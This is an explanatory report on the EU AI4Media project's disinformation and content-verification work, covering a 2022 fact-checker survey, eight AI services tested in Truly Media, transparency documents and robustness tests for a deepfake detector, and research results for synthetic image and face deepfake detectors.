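# AI4Media's work on disinformation detection and content verification

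## The AI4Media project, its partners and what fact-checkers asked for

AI4Media was a European research network that developed artificial intelligence (AI) for the media sector. According to its *Initial Call Documentation* (2021), the project started on 1 September 2020 and had a duration of 48 months, which took it to the end of August 2024. The European Union funded it through its Horizon 2020 research programme, under call ICT-48-2020, "Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres". Its 30 partners were nine universities, nine research centres and twelve industrial partners, a category that includes the broadcasters, according to *AI technology for an ethical and trustworthy European media landscape* on CORDIS, the EU's research database. The Centre for Research and Technology Hellas (CERTH), a Greek research centre in Thessaloniki, coordinated the work.

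Much of that work was general research on machine learning, privacy and multimedia analysis. To connect it with practice, the partners set up seven use cases in which media organisations defined requirements and tested the technology. These covered disinformation, news production, video production, social science and humanities research, games, artistic co-creation, and content organisation and moderation. According to CORDIS's *A European Excellence Centre for Media, Society and Democracy*, by August 2024 the partners had developed and evaluated 11 demonstrators across the seven use cases and written nine white papers.

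The broadcaster Deutsche Welle and the software company Athens Technology Center (ATC) ran the first use case, on disinformation, which is false or misleading information spread with harmful intent. AI4Media's *AI for Social Media and Against Disinformation* describes its two topics as verifying content from social media, with a focus on material made with AI, and detecting disinformation narratives, the misleading storylines that run through many posts and accounts.

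### What a journalist has to check

Content verification means checking whether a photo, video, recording or post is authentic and shows what the person posting it claims. An authentic item can still be shared with a false description. The European Commission's *An arms race over disinformation* describes how, one winter, social media users shared several videos of peaceful demonstrations as evidence that Islamist radicals were overrunning Europe's Christmas markets. They claimed that the crowd in one video had broken up the opening ceremony in Brussels. A separate photo, of a market surrounded by heavy security, was AI-generated.

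A journalist who receives the Brussels clip might search for earlier copies, compare the buildings with known pictures of the place, and try to establish who filmed it and when. These checks can expose the false caption, which software that looks for traces of manipulation cannot do because the footage is real. The photo, however, is synthetic media, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has wholly or partly generated. A detector, a model that estimates whether an item is synthetic or manipulated, may help with the photo.

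If someone used AI to put a real politician's face on one of the demonstrators, the clip would become a deepfake, synthetic media that convincingly imitates a real person. Cutting out the calm minutes, or adding shouts from another event, would make it a "cheap fake", a simple edit that needs no AI. If a detector flagged the untouched clip as fake, that would be a false positive, and the journalist might throw away genuine evidence.

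*AI Support Needed to Counteract Disinformation* (2022), a white paper by DW Innovation and ATC iLab, the two teams behind the use case, says that fact-checking organisations cannot afford errors such as declaring a real video a deepfake. Deutsche Welle's *AI for counteracting disinformation* (2022) includes a scenario set in the late 2030s in which software identifies a video of a health minister as a deepfake. A journalist still double-checks the result because a mistake could have legal consequences for the publisher.

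### Who did what

Deutsche Welle is Germany's international public broadcaster and publishes in 30 languages. Its innovation team took on collecting requirements, co-designing prototypes and running user tests, according to DW Innovation's *AI4media*, published at the launch. ATC is a Greek company, founded in 1987, that sells software to news agencies, broadcasters and publishers. It worked with Deutsche Welle to integrate the new services into an existing product so that journalists could try them.

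The services came from research institutes. AI4Media's *Eight new AI services to support future media verification work* (2024) credits four of the eight to Fraunhofer IDMT, a German institute for digital media technology that worked on audio, and three to CERTH. The remaining one, for text, came from CEA, the French atomic energy commission, which also has a large computing department. DW Innovation's *Wrapping Up AI4MEDIA* names a fourth technical partner, Italy's National Research Council (CNR), though none of the eight services is credited to it. According to AI4Media, CNR brought in two groups, one specialising in text classification and the other in searching large multimedia collections.

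IBM Research Europe, in Dublin, had the narrower task of working with CERTH on the robustness of the video deepfake detector. A robust detector stays accurate even when an attacker makes imperceptible changes to a video to fool it. According to DW Innovation's *AI in Media Tools*, Deutsche Welle and IBM also wrote a guide that explains the robustness tests to managers without a technical background.

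Deutsche Welle and ATC planned to extend two existing products. Truly Media, which they had developed together, is a web platform where teams verify content. Tsabouraki (2025), in *vera.ai results integrated in Truly Media*, describes three stages of work on the platform. Users first collect social media posts through keyword searches, then sort them into collections and assign tasks to colleagues, and finally verify the most important items with a checklist and a set of tools. ATC names Reuters, Amnesty International and the German broadcaster ZDF among the platform's users.

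TruthNest, which belonged to ATC alone, analysed accounts on Twitter (now X). Its statistics on an account's activity, network and influence helped users identify bots and trolls. The 2020 plans focused mainly on this kind of analysis. ATC expected to add topic detection, the grouping of similar posts, user classification and hate speech detection, along with searches for duplicate audio and video. The focus later shifted to video and audio. Of the eight services on the 2024 list, seven handled one or the other, and all eight ran in a test version of Truly Media.

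### VRT and the place of fact-checkers

The role of VRT, the public broadcaster of Belgium's Flemish Community, is less clear. The European Commission names it beside Deutsche Welle as an organisation that tested AI4Media's verification tools in real-world settings, but does not identify the tools. VRT had its own use case, the Smart News Assistant, and was also interested in verification. *AI for News* (Libot, Bauwens and Lemay, 2022) reports a February 2022 survey of 49 journalists, editors, news strategists and creative staff, 32 of them from VRT. About 80% of respondents were interested or very interested in a toolbox for checking claims, images and videos, compared with 69% for a dashboard to monitor the news and 59% for help with repackaging stories. Many such verification tools already existed, according to the paper, but they tended to be complex and only experts used them.

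AI4Media's *AI for News*, the project's page on this use case, mentions a warning about fake news that would appear while a journalist prepares an article. The tools VRT is on record as trying, however, are production aids. AI4Media's *How can we integrate AI successfully in news production?* (2024), written by a VRT design researcher, describes a tool that turns an existing article, recording or video into bullet-point summaries, short videos or Instagram posts. AI4Media's *New Use Cases Demo Videos Now Live!* adds still-frame extraction and video summarising. VRT may well have tried a detector too, but only Deutsche Welle is on record as testing named verification services, and its own media staff did much of that testing.

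No dedicated fact-checking organisation was a member of the consortium. The partner list in Fraunhofer IDMT's *AI4Media* includes three broadcasters (Deutsche Welle, VRT and Italy's RAI) and the Dutch media archive Sound and Vision. Two of the broadcasters have fact-checkers on staff. VRT describes a fact-checking team whose work has included examining the use of a VRT presenter's image with an AI-dubbed voice. A fact-checker and a verification expert from Deutsche Welle appear in re:publica's 2021 conference video *Debunking fake news with collaboration and AI*.

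EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, and the European Broadcasting Union were associate members outside the consortium. AI4Media's *Associate member* describes the status as carrying no legal obligations and bringing invitations to comment on progress and test early versions. Independent fact-checkers contributed to AI4Media mainly by answering a survey, whereas the parallel EU project AI4Trust made three fact-checking services full partners: Maldita.es in Spain, Ellinika Hoaxes in Greece and Demagog in Poland.

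### The survey of 2022

Deutsche Welle and ATC questioned 19 European specialists in the first half of 2022. Of these, 79% worked for fact-checking or news organisations in jobs directly related to verification, and the rest were disinformation experts who knew the work well. The two partners chose respondents to reflect how specialised the work was at the time. The sample was therefore not random, and the results cannot be generalised to all European fact-checkers. The partners also had a stake in the answers because they were developing the kind of tool they asked about.

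The survey had 19 respondents, so each accounts for about 5 percentage points, and headcounts are a better guide than percentages. DW Innovation and ATC iLab report that 84% (16 people) had a high or moderate need for AI support in detecting wholly synthetic items. The figure was 89% (17 people) for synthetic elements in an otherwise conventional item, 89% for disinformation narratives, and 90% for AI functions with "trustworthy AI" features. If everyone answered every question, 89% and 90% both represent 17 people, rounded differently, and are only one respondent above the 84%. The survey supports the claim that nearly all of these specialists wanted help with each of the four, but the differences are too small to rank them.

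The answers differ a little more when only "high" needs are counted. Fifteen people had a high need for trustworthy features, twelve for the detection of manipulated items and eleven for the detection of wholly synthetic ones. Trustworthy features are information that lets a user judge a result: how the model reached it, what data the developers trained the model on, how well the model withstands attack and whether it complies with the law. None of the respondents had come across a verification tool with dedicated features of this kind. One warned that people would not trust a "black box" detector. Another explained that some users accept a detector's result only as an "alert" that starts a manual investigation.

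The survey also asked how important AI support was for each type of media.

| Type of media | "Important" or "very important" | People out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | 84% | 16 |
| Video | 68% | 13 |
| Text | 68% | 13 |
| Spoken word | 58% | 11 |
| Audio | 53% | 10 |
| Other images, such as illustrations | 52% | 10 |

Photos rank first here, but video leads if only "very important" answers count, by eleven people to nine. Audio ranks near the bottom either way, yet five of the eight services on the 2024 list dealt with audio and none with photos. The partners' skills probably explain some of this, since Fraunhofer IDMT alone supplied four of the five audio services. DW Innovation and ATC iLab had also cautioned that constraints such as a lack of suitable data might rule out solutions for some of the needs.

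The written answers were more specific. For photos, respondents wanted to recognise artificial portraits, which often serve as profile pictures on social media, and to see whether someone had changed the background, the light or a person's age or expression. For audio, they wanted to know whether a voice belonged to the supposed speaker. For video, they asked about added or deleted elements and lip movements that do not match the sound. The white paper also calls for efforts to lower the high rate of false positives in existing deepfake detectors. Respondents needed quick answers for every medium. Several requests had little to do with detecting fakes. Respondents wanted alerts when a new item matches one that another fact-checker has already debunked, tools that work in languages other than English, and a way to trace a narrative to its origin. Seventeen of the 19 wanted help identifying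 the actors and networks behind such narratives.

Most respondents thought well of AI in their work. Thirteen agreed that it was an important element of verification, and only three considered it overrated. Some comments were much less positive, though, and were directly relevant to what the project set out to build. One respondent knew a system that picks out suspicious social media posts for human review, and reported that 85% of its suggestions were unsuitable for fact-checking, or "AI noise". A second rarely encountered deepfakes and dealt mostly with cheap fakes, which were too crude to need AI to detect. A third called AI tools "rarely helpful" against deepfakes, citing a low hit rate, a lack of transparency and the fees. This respondent expected human logic and intuition to do better "for the foreseeable future".

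Each of these views comes from one person, and there is no count of how many colleagues shared it. They also date from the first half of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT that November and before convincing image generators were widely available. The remark about deepfakes is probably the most outdated. One of the 19 wrote that mass-produced AI disinformation was not yet a big problem but might soon become one. By mid-2024, DW Innovation (2024) was describing an "ever-growing tide" of misinformation and disinformation that included fabricated content. The European Commission has since cited a steady rise in AI-generated disinformation reported by the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded monitoring hub. Simpler fakes also still circulate. In the Christmas market case, real footage with a false story attached spread alongside the synthetic photo.

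## The verification services built into a test version of Truly Media

By February 2024, Deutsche Welle and ATC had built eight AI services into a test version of Truly Media, an unreleased copy of the platform where they could try each service alongside the checks journalists already make. AI4Media describes the eight services as follows.

| Service | Input | What it looks for | What the user sees | Developer |
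|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detection | Video | Manipulated faces | A probability for each face and one for the whole video | CERTH |
| Video summary | Video | The most relevant parts | A shortened version | CERTH |
| Synthetic speech, Descript only | Audio | Speech from Descript's voice generator | An alert with the level of evidence | Fraunhofer IDMT |
| Synthetic speech, broader | Audio | Speech from a wider range of generators | "Detected" or "not detected" | CERTH |
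| Copied passages | Audio | Sections that repeat within a recording | Possible duplicates, highlighted | Fraunhofer IDMT |
| Audio matching | Two or more audio files | Segments that the files share | The matching segments | Fraunhofer IDMT |
| Microphone classification | Audio | The microphone used and any change of device | An alert to a possible change in recording conditions | Fraunhofer IDMT |
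| Synthetic text | The text of a tweet | Writing by the language model GPT-2 | "AI" or "human" | CEA |

Some of these services were narrow. Descript sells editing software that can generate speech in a cloned voice, and a negative result from a detector built for Descript does not rule out another company's generator. CERTH intended its own speech detector to cover a wider range. The GPT-2 text detector targeted a model from 2019, and ChatGPT had been public for more than a year by the time of the announcement, so a result of "human" could not rule out a newer model. DW Innovation's *GAI and LLMs in Content Verification* (2024) acknowledges that the test version did not use the latest generation of AI. The video summariser saves time for journalists who have several long clips to get through, but it does not assess authenticity.

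### Signs of editing in a recording

Three of the Fraunhofer IDMT services can help find edits that can be made without AI. For example, a forger might copy a politician's "yes" to a harmless interview question and paste it after a question about taking bribes. People do not pronounce a word exactly the same way twice, so if two passages match almost perfectly, one is probably a copy of the other. The service for copied passages would highlight both.

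If an interview contains no usable "yes", a forger may take one from another recording. Every microphone strengthens some frequencies, weakens others and adds a little noise, so the inserted word carries traces of the device that recorded it. A change of microphone during a supposedly continuous answer therefore suggests a splice. AI4Media lists a paper on this approach, *Audio Splicing Detection and Localization Based on Acquisition Device Traces*, among its publications.

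Both signs can have innocent explanations. A radio report may repeat a jingle or replay a quotation, and an interviewer may switch from a studio microphone to a phone. Neither sign would appear if the forger had only deleted a word. To find a deletion, a journalist has to find the original recording. Audio matching, which is useful against cheap fakes, can then show which segments the two files share, and the journalist can listen closely to whatever appears in only one of them.

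### The unnamed ninth service

DW Innovation shows nine services in a diagram in its later article on trust in media tools, and also counts nine in its 2024 article on generative AI. AI4Media gives the same number in its announcement of a demonstration video. None of these texts names the additional service.

CNR may well have built the ninth service. DW Innovation lists it among the technical partners for the new components, yet it built none of the first eight. A service for text classification or multimedia search would fit CNR's specialisms. But this is an inference from a list of partners, and the ninth could instead be another service from CERTH, such as a detector for synthetic images.

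### Photos, narratives and networks

The eight known services meet only some of the needs that fact-checkers reported in 2022. Five handle audio, but none is dedicated to photos. Fraunhofer IDMT's work on a separate project may have contributed to this imbalance. The institute's *Content Verification Toolbox* mentions DIGGER, a project to integrate audio forensic tools into Truly Media.

The deepfake detector offers some help with photos. AI4Media's *Intermediate toolset for robust, explainable, fair, and privacy-preserving AI* (2023) describes it as a service for both images and videos, and its user guide covers analysis times for both. It could therefore assess a portrait with a swapped face. Detecting a wholly synthetic street scene, such as the photo of the guarded Christmas market, is a different task from detecting a face swap.

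Deutsche Welle had planned to cover more. At the launch, DW Innovation named synthetic image detection, user classification, the detection of similar users and trend monitoring among the new functions, but none of the four is on the 2024 list. AI4Media did develop a synthetic image detector, RINE, with the EU project vera.ai. According to AI4Media (2024), RINE reached journalists through a browser plugin. Tsabouraki reports that Truly Media later gained synthetic image detection through vera.ai.

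The gap was wider for disinformation narratives, one of the use case's two topics, and the networks behind them. None of the eight services analyses how a story spreads or which accounts promote it. TruthNest, ATC's tool for analysing Twitter accounts, was the obvious tool to add these functions to, and AI4Media (2023) still named it as a demonstrator that September.

By then Twitter had ended free access to its data, on which TruthNest depended. *7 Best Twitter Bot Checkers 2025*, a blog post by the software vendor AirDroid, lists TruthNest among the tools affected and reports that most such tools have been taken down. The post is weak evidence and does not state outright that TruthNest closed. Still, the February 2024 announcement mentions only Truly Media. TruthNest probably stopped working, or lost most of its value, before the partners could add what they had planned. The ninth service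 could in principle have filled part of the gap, but DW Innovation described all nine tools as having "a focus on forensics", which makes a service for tracking narratives less likely.

None of the eight services provides the alerts that respondents wanted for items that another fact-checker has already debunked. Audio matching comes closest, but the journalist has to supply both recordings.

### Three documents for one detector

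The partners chose one service, the deepfake detector, to try out the trustworthy features that fact-checkers had asked for. The detector might give a face a score of 80%, and a journalist has to decide what to do with it. DW Innovation describes three documents, each for a different group of readers.

CERTH's developers wrote a model card, a technical summary of a machine-learning model. It covers the model's intended use, the factors that affect its performance, the datasets and metrics, the quantitative results and the caveats. An engineer can use it to check whether the developers tested the model on material similar to what a newsroom receives.

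Deutsche Welle and CERTH then rewrote the card for AI governance managers, who assess whether a media organisation should use a system. Their version explains in plain language:

- what problem the service addresses and which tasks are out of scope
- who created it, how it works and which version is running
- which models and datasets it uses
- what affects its accuracy and how the developers measured its performance
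- how it performs under attack

They also added a section on wider issues, including legal compliance, privacy, fairness and sustainability.

The third document, by a business manager at ATC, is a short guide for journalists. It explains how to use the service, how to interpret a result and how accurate the results are. It also covers why false positives and false negatives occur, how to get the best possible analysis and how long an analysis takes.

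ATC made the information available in the test version through a menu section called "Transparent AI" and a link in the results window, "Learn more about this AI service", which a journalist can open while looking at a score. DW Innovation says that ATC built the guide into the software, but does not specify where each of the other documents appears.

All three documents describe the detector in general, so they can explain why false positives happen but not why a particular face scored 80%. They only partly meet the respondents' wish to know how a model reached its result. Other AI4Media research came closer to explaining individual results. The 2023 toolset report includes work on visual explanations for synthetic audio detection. CERTH also developed a method that shows which fragments and objects in a video most influenced an automatic summary, though AI4Media's booklet on trustworthy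 AI presents it as an aid for video editors and researchers.

Producing the documents for a single service took considerable effort. According to DW Innovation, the work can be time-consuming because the developer, the platform operator and the broadcaster must cooperate. Fitting such complex information into a clear interface also remained difficult.

### The deepfake detector under attack

The model card and the managers' version also report how the detector performs when someone tries to fool it. An attacker may want to pass off a deepfake as real, or may alter a genuine video so that the detector flags it, hoping that a platform will remove it. Gray (2023) explains in *Exploring Transparent Robustness for AI Powered Media Tools* that Deutsche Welle wanted verification specialists and managers to know how far they could trust the detector during such attacks.

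IBM and CERTH ran the evaluation with IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, open-source software that simulates attacks and defences. They first assumed an attacker with full access to the model, and found that the attack reduced the detector's performance while leaving little or no trace. They then tested the more likely case of an attacker who can only submit videos and see the results. The AI4Media figures below are for this second case and show balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of deepfakes that the detector catches and the share of real videos that it correctly accepts. Random guessing would score 50%.

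| Test dataset | No attack | Under attack | Under attack, with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebDF-V2 | 80.6% | 25.3% | 50% |
| FaceForensics++ | 69.6% | 32.6% | 50% |
| WildDeepFake | 81.4% | 24.8% | 50% |

Under attack, the detector did much worse than guessing. The partners tried two defences, which compress or blur each frame before the analysis to remove the attacker's changes. Both appear to bring accuracy back up to 50%, but only because the detector then classified every video as real, including all the fakes. A journalist would have seen no false positives, but could not have used the result to judge whether a video was real.

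The same report gives more encouraging results for the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a detector's scores rank fakes above real videos, regardless of the cutoff for calling a video fake. With compression in place, the AUC under attack was about 89% on CelebDF-V2 and WildDeepFake and 73% on FaceForensics++, only two or three percentage points below the undefended detector's AUC in normal conditions. The scores apparently still separated most fakes from real videos, but the fakes no longer reached the cutoff. A lower cutoff might have recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the partners did not report testing one, and an attacker might adapt to it.

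Compression also did little harm when there was no attack. Accuracy rose slightly on two datasets and fell by almost three points on FaceForensics++. Blurring lowered accuracy by about ten points on the two datasets where the partners tried it. The partners also suggested monitoring the service for series of nearly identical requests from one user, which could reveal an attack in progress but might flag legitimate users too.

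Gray and DW Innovation both write that CERTH and IBM "enhanced" the detector's robustness. The published figures support only the more modest claim that the partners found a serious weakness and documented it for the people who would decide whether to use the service. *Final toolset in robust, explainable, fair, and privacy-preserving AI* (Halimi, Holohan and colleagues, 2024) does not mention a later retest, and its chapter on robustness covers a single study on a different subject.

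IBM and CERTH also examined whether the detector treated different groups of people equally and which groups were more susceptible to attacks. AI4Media reports that they found several biases in tests on two standard deepfake datasets. The detector may therefore be less accurate than average for some people in the videos a newsroom checks.

### Tests with users

Deutsche Welle evaluated the services with its own media professionals. The tests covered how well the services fitted into verification work and whether they met business requirements, including those for trustworthy AI. DW Innovation refers readers to AI4Media's resources library for all results. However, the category for use cases and demonstrations on the project's *Public Reports* page is empty, although most other categories contain several reports. CORDIS records that the partners evaluated the demonstrators but does not include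 their findings.

Although the project set out to test technology in practice, the public accounts leave out how many people took part, what they checked, how often a service misled them and whether they would have wanted any of the eight services in their daily work.

The accounts also differ on how realistic the tests were. The European Commission says the services were tested in real-world settings. DW Innovation stated in mid-2024 that the prototype had so far been used only by test users, "not by actual investigators in a newsroom". DW Innovation ran the tests and is more specific, so its account is more reliable. The services had probably not contributed to a live investigation by then, and the test version was still unreleased after the project ended.

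### AdVerif.AI's verification system

AI4Media also funded tools from outside the consortium. In its first open call, it selected ten projects from 60 proposals and offered each up to €50,000. One grant went to AdVerif.AI, an Israeli start-up, for CIMA, a system that helps teams collect evidence during verification. The work ran from March to October 2022.

Unlike the detectors, CIMA addressed the difficulty of combining tools and sharing findings. An investigator may use one tool to search for earlier copies of a photo and another to examine the account that posted it, then keep the findings in notes that colleagues cannot easily follow. In the project summary published by AI4Media, AdVerif.AI promised to bring the leading tools for open-source intelligence (research with publicly available information) into one interface. It also promised checklists, an interface modelled on Twitter messages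 for sharing investigations, and evidence storage with time-stamped electronic signatures. These signatures can help a fact-checker show that a saved post has not changed since it was captured, even if its author has deleted the original.

According to the same summary, the system would save 20% to 40% of the time needed for verification. AdVerif.AI delivered a fully working version that early users tested successfully (AI4Media, 2023). It included the integrated tools, the messaging interface and the signed evidence storage, and a private version allowed teams to work confidentially. The time saving was still an estimate, based on AdVerif.AI's work with fact-checkers and their feedback, and the range was the same as originally promised. The company did not report measured times or the number of testers. After the grant, it was considering improvements to the interface and more support for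 collaboration.

Two research grants from the same call addressed needs that the Truly Media services did not meet. AI4Media describes a British project to train a system on articles by fact-checkers such as Full Fact so that it can explain why a claim is wrong. The GATE Institute in Bulgaria proposed work on detecting fake content in countries with few fact-checkers or tools, where there was little guidance on adapting detection methods to a new language. Neither project's system is among the eight services in the test version.

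## How the detectors work and how well they performed on unfamiliar fakes

AI4Media's research on detection went well beyond the services in Truly Media. Its last results appear in the project report *Final Version of Human- and Society-centered AI algorithms* (Sebe, Formentini and colleagues, September 2024). The scores are for the detectors as they were then, tested mostly on standard research datasets.

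### Accuracy, AUC and equal error rate

Accuracy is the share of items that a detector classifies correctly. Most detectors produce a score, so accuracy depends on the cutoff above which an item counts as fake. Accuracy can also be misleading when fakes are rare. If 95 of 100 clips are real, a detector that labels every clip "real" is 95% accurate but finds none of the fakes.

The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

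Raising a detector's cutoff for calling an item fake makes it flag fewer real items but miss more fakes. At one cutoff, the share of real items it flags equals the share of fakes it misses. That share is the equal error rate (EER), and lower is better.

### Why unfamiliar fakes are difficult

Every generator leaves slight traces in its output, and a detector can score very well by learning the traces of the generators in its training data. Generalisation, which means recognising fakes from other generators or datasets, is the central difficulty in this field because a journalist rarely knows which software produced a suspicious image.

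*Second generation of Human- and Society-centered AI algorithms* (Foteinopoulou, Coccomini and colleagues, 2023) describes a CERTH experiment that isolates the problem of detecting images from an unfamiliar generator. A detector trained on images from the generator StyleGAN2 reached an AUC of 0.999 on other StyleGAN2 images, but only 0.605 on images from Latent Diffusion, a newer type of generator. A detector trained only on Latent Diffusion images scored 0.999 on other Latent Diffusion images and 0.592 on StyleGAN2 images. A detector trained on both scored 0.999 on each.

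The remedy is simple if developers have examples from the generator that made the fakes, but they cannot have examples from generators that do not exist yet. AI4Media's *Technological Highlights* therefore lists constant retraining on current data as a need.

The subject of the images matters too. A detector trained on StyleGAN2 images of churches scored only 0.537 on human faces from the same generator. CERTH raised this to 0.594 by training on the most realistic fakes instead of a random selection. The aim was to make the detector rely on traces that do not depend on what the picture shows. The same change raised the score from 0.775 to 0.835 for a detector trained on faces and tested on churches.

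### How RINE works

CERTH's image detector RINE builds on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP's image encoder processes a picture in successive layers. The early layers capture fine detail such as texture, while the last ones capture what the picture shows. An earlier method, the Universal Fake Detector (UFD), used only the last layer. Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Leveraging Representations from Intermediate Encoder-blocks for Synthetic Image Detection*, reasoned that traces left by an image generator are more likely to survive in the earlier layers.

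RINE analyses an image in five steps:

1. It crops a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the centre. It does not shrink the image, since resizing can erase the traces.
2. CLIP passes the crop through 24 layers, and RINE takes one vector (a list of 1,024 numbers) from each. CLIP is frozen, meaning that training leaves it unchanged.
3. A small trainable network converts each vector into features that are more useful for separating real images from fakes.
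4. RINE merges the 24 versions of each feature into one, using learned weights for the layers.
5. A second small network turns the merged features into a probability that the image is fake.

The fourth step is a weighted sum:

$$\tilde{K}_{ik} = \sum_{l=1}^{n} w_{lk} \, K_{ilk}$$

Here $K_{ilk}$ is the value of feature $k$ at layer $l$ for image $i$, $w_{lk}$ is the weight of that layer for that feature, and $n$ is the number of layers. The weights for each feature are positive and add up to 1. If a feature is most informative at the sixth layer, training can raise that layer's weight for the feature and lower the weights of the other layers.

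The training penalises wrong answers and uses a contrastive objective, which pulls the features of images with the same label together and pushes those of real and fake images apart. CLIP itself is not trained, so the best version had only 6.3 million parameters to learn and took about eight minutes to train on one graphics card.

### RINE's scores

Koutlis and Papadopoulos trained that version on images of cars, cats, chairs and horses, using real photos and fakes from a single generator, ProGAN. They tested it on 20 datasets, 19 of which came from other generators or editing methods. RINE averaged 91.5% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for UFD, the best earlier method in the comparison.

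The researchers removed parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The right-hand column leaves out the GAN test sets, which makes it the harder test of generalisation, because ProGAN is itself a GAN, an older family of generators.

| Version of RINE | Accuracy, all 20 sets | Accuracy, non-GAN sets |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.5% | 88.3% |
| Without learned layer weights | 90.5% | 87.0% |
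| Without the contrastive objective | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| With CLIP's last layer only | 82.5% | 77.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement over UFD therefore came from the additional layers. The other two components helped by a point or two.

Some results were weaker than the average. Accuracy was 68.3% on SAN, a method for sharpening low-resolution pictures, and 76.1% on images from a diffusion model listed as Guided. RINE still gave most fakes higher scores than real images in both sets, so a different cutoff would have improved accuracy. But a journalist with one image from an unknown source has no way to choose that cutoff. Koutlis and Papadopoulos also picked the best of 48 configurations, apparently by their results on the test sets, so the average may slightly overstate RINE's performance.

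Ordinary changes to the images also reduced accuracy. Average accuracy fell to 82.7% when the researchers randomly applied blurring, cropping, compression and noise, and to 88.7% with compression alone.

RINE generalised much better than its predecessors across the 20 standard sets, but this did not carry over to Midjourney and DALL-E 3, two commercial generators that people were using by then. In a test from the original paper that Sebe and colleagues leave out, the ProGAN-trained version was 34.2% accurate on Midjourney images and 21.1% accurate on DALL-E 3 images. Training on images from a diffusion model instead raised accuracy to 92.4% for Midjourney, but only to 47.2% for DALL-E 3.

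### Face deepfakes

CERTH also compared four types of neural network on manipulated faces. It trained each one on the FaceForensics++ dataset and tested it on that dataset, on Celeb-DF (also used in the robustness tests) and on DFDC, a large collection of face swaps. One version of each network classified faces as real or fake, and the other was meant to name the manipulation method, which would give a journalist something closer to an explanation. The table shows the EER for single video frames.

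| Network | Task | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | Real or fake | 4.02% | 36.70% | 36.84% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Name the method | 3.64% | 42.08% | 38.52% |
| PVT-V2 | Real or fake | 3.91% | 36.07% | 36.66% |
| PVT-V2 | Name the method | 2.93% | 43.27% | 40.36% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | Real or fake | 1.62% | 38.98% | 38.70% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | Name the method | 1.71% | 46.26% | 44.41% |
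| SwinV2 | Real or fake | 2.18% | 34.01% | 36.76% |
| SwinV2 | Name the method | 1.94% | 45.05% | 43.80% |

A good score on the training dataset did not predict good scores on the others. Of the real-or-fake models, ConvNeXtV2 had the lowest EER on FaceForensics++ but the highest on both unfamiliar datasets. All four models that identified the method generalised worse than the real-or-fake versions, although three did slightly better on the training dataset. CERTH suggests that the real-or-fake models benefit from more varied examples in each category.

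The models could fail even on a familiar method when the fakes came from a new dataset. EfficientNetV2 recognised 95% of the fakes labelled "FaceSwap" in FaceForensics++, but none of those with the same label in FakeAVCeleb. The datasets probably differ in software versions, video quality or compression, so fakes with the same label may contain rather different traces. Better training data helped. Models trained on the higher-quality DF-Platter dataset recognised 63% to 69% of the fakes made with another method, FSGAN, in an unfamiliar collection.

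### What these error rates would mean for 1,000 clips

Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 clips and 50 of them are fake. The share of fakes is invented, and the example applies EfficientNetV2's error rates for single frames to whole clips.

| | EER of 4.02% | EER of 36.70% |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips flagged, out of 50 | 48 | 32 |
| Real clips flagged, out of 950 | 38 | 349 |
| Share of flagged clips that are fake | 56% | 8% |

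Even at the lower error rate, 44% of the alerts would be false positives because real clips far outnumber fake ones. At the higher rate, the newsroom would have 381 alerts to investigate and would still miss 18 fakes. If half of the clips were fake, 96% of the alerts would be correct at the lower rate and 63% at the higher one.

CERTH had made the same point in 2023, when it tested a detector that could also answer "unsure". The researchers set aside some images to choose a confidence threshold, and the model gave no verdict if neither "real" nor "fake" reached it. Foteinopoulou and colleagues report that the share of real faces in Celeb-DF wrongly labelled fake fell from 13% to 1.8%, a reduction that fact-checkers worried about false accusations would want.

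With this option, the share of fakes that the model caught fell from 39% to 6%, and it left 67% of the fakes and 38% of the real faces undecided. In the newsroom example, it would flag about 17 real clips instead of 124, but only 3 fakes instead of 20. About 15% of its alerts would be correct, barely more than the 14% before. On DFDC, the model still labelled 54% of the fakes "real". The method guarantees a chosen level of reliability only for material similar to the images that the researchers set aside, and unfamiliar fakes are by definition different.

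### Videos with several people

CNR worked with CERTH and the University of Florence on MINTIME, a detector for video deepfakes. It addresses a weakness of models that examine one face per video. If a forger alters only one of three people in a scene, such a model may pick an unaltered face.

MINTIME finds all the faces in a video, groups them by person and follows each person over time, then gives a single result for the whole video. Its internal weights also indicate whose face looks manipulated and when. On ForgeryNet videos showing more than one person, it reached 86.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for a model that considered only one person. The training videos also came from ForgeryNet. On a preview version of DFDC, a dataset it had not trained on, MINTIME had an AUC of 0.779.

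CNR and Florence also compared three network types on manipulation methods missing from the training data. The Vision Transformer, which needs many examples, generalised best when trained on several methods, but it produced more false positives. The ranking changed on the DFDC preview, where a related design, the Swin Transformer, did best with an AUC of 0.712. The Vision Transformer reached 0.572 and a conventional network 0.501, which is no better than guessing.

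### New fakes for training and traces of geometry

Researchers at the Politehnica university in Bucharest tried to create the missing variety. One network makes small changes to real faces and learns to get the results past an existing detector. A second network checks that the altered faces still look realistic. The researchers then retrain the detector on these fakes and repeat the process.

After 30 rounds, the detector's AUC on Celeb-DF had risen from 0.689 to 0.783, and using three different generators together raised it to 0.813. Most of the improvement came early, and on the DFDC preview it stopped after about 20 rounds. Earlier methods had scored higher on Celeb-DF. The same group had reached 0.826 a year before by running training images through about 80 networks that each left different traces. A rival method in that earlier comparison, which trains on images blended with altered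 copies of themselves, scored 0.932.

SurFake, a detector from the University of Florence, estimates which way each part of a face's surface points, on the theory that manipulation disturbs this geometry. Surface information alone gave an average accuracy of 72% to 76%, depending on the network. Adding it to the colour image raised the best result from 98.2% to 98.5%, but one network did not improve. The tests used only the FaceForensics++ dataset, so they do not show whether geometry helps with unfamiliar fakes.

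### Speech detection and smaller models

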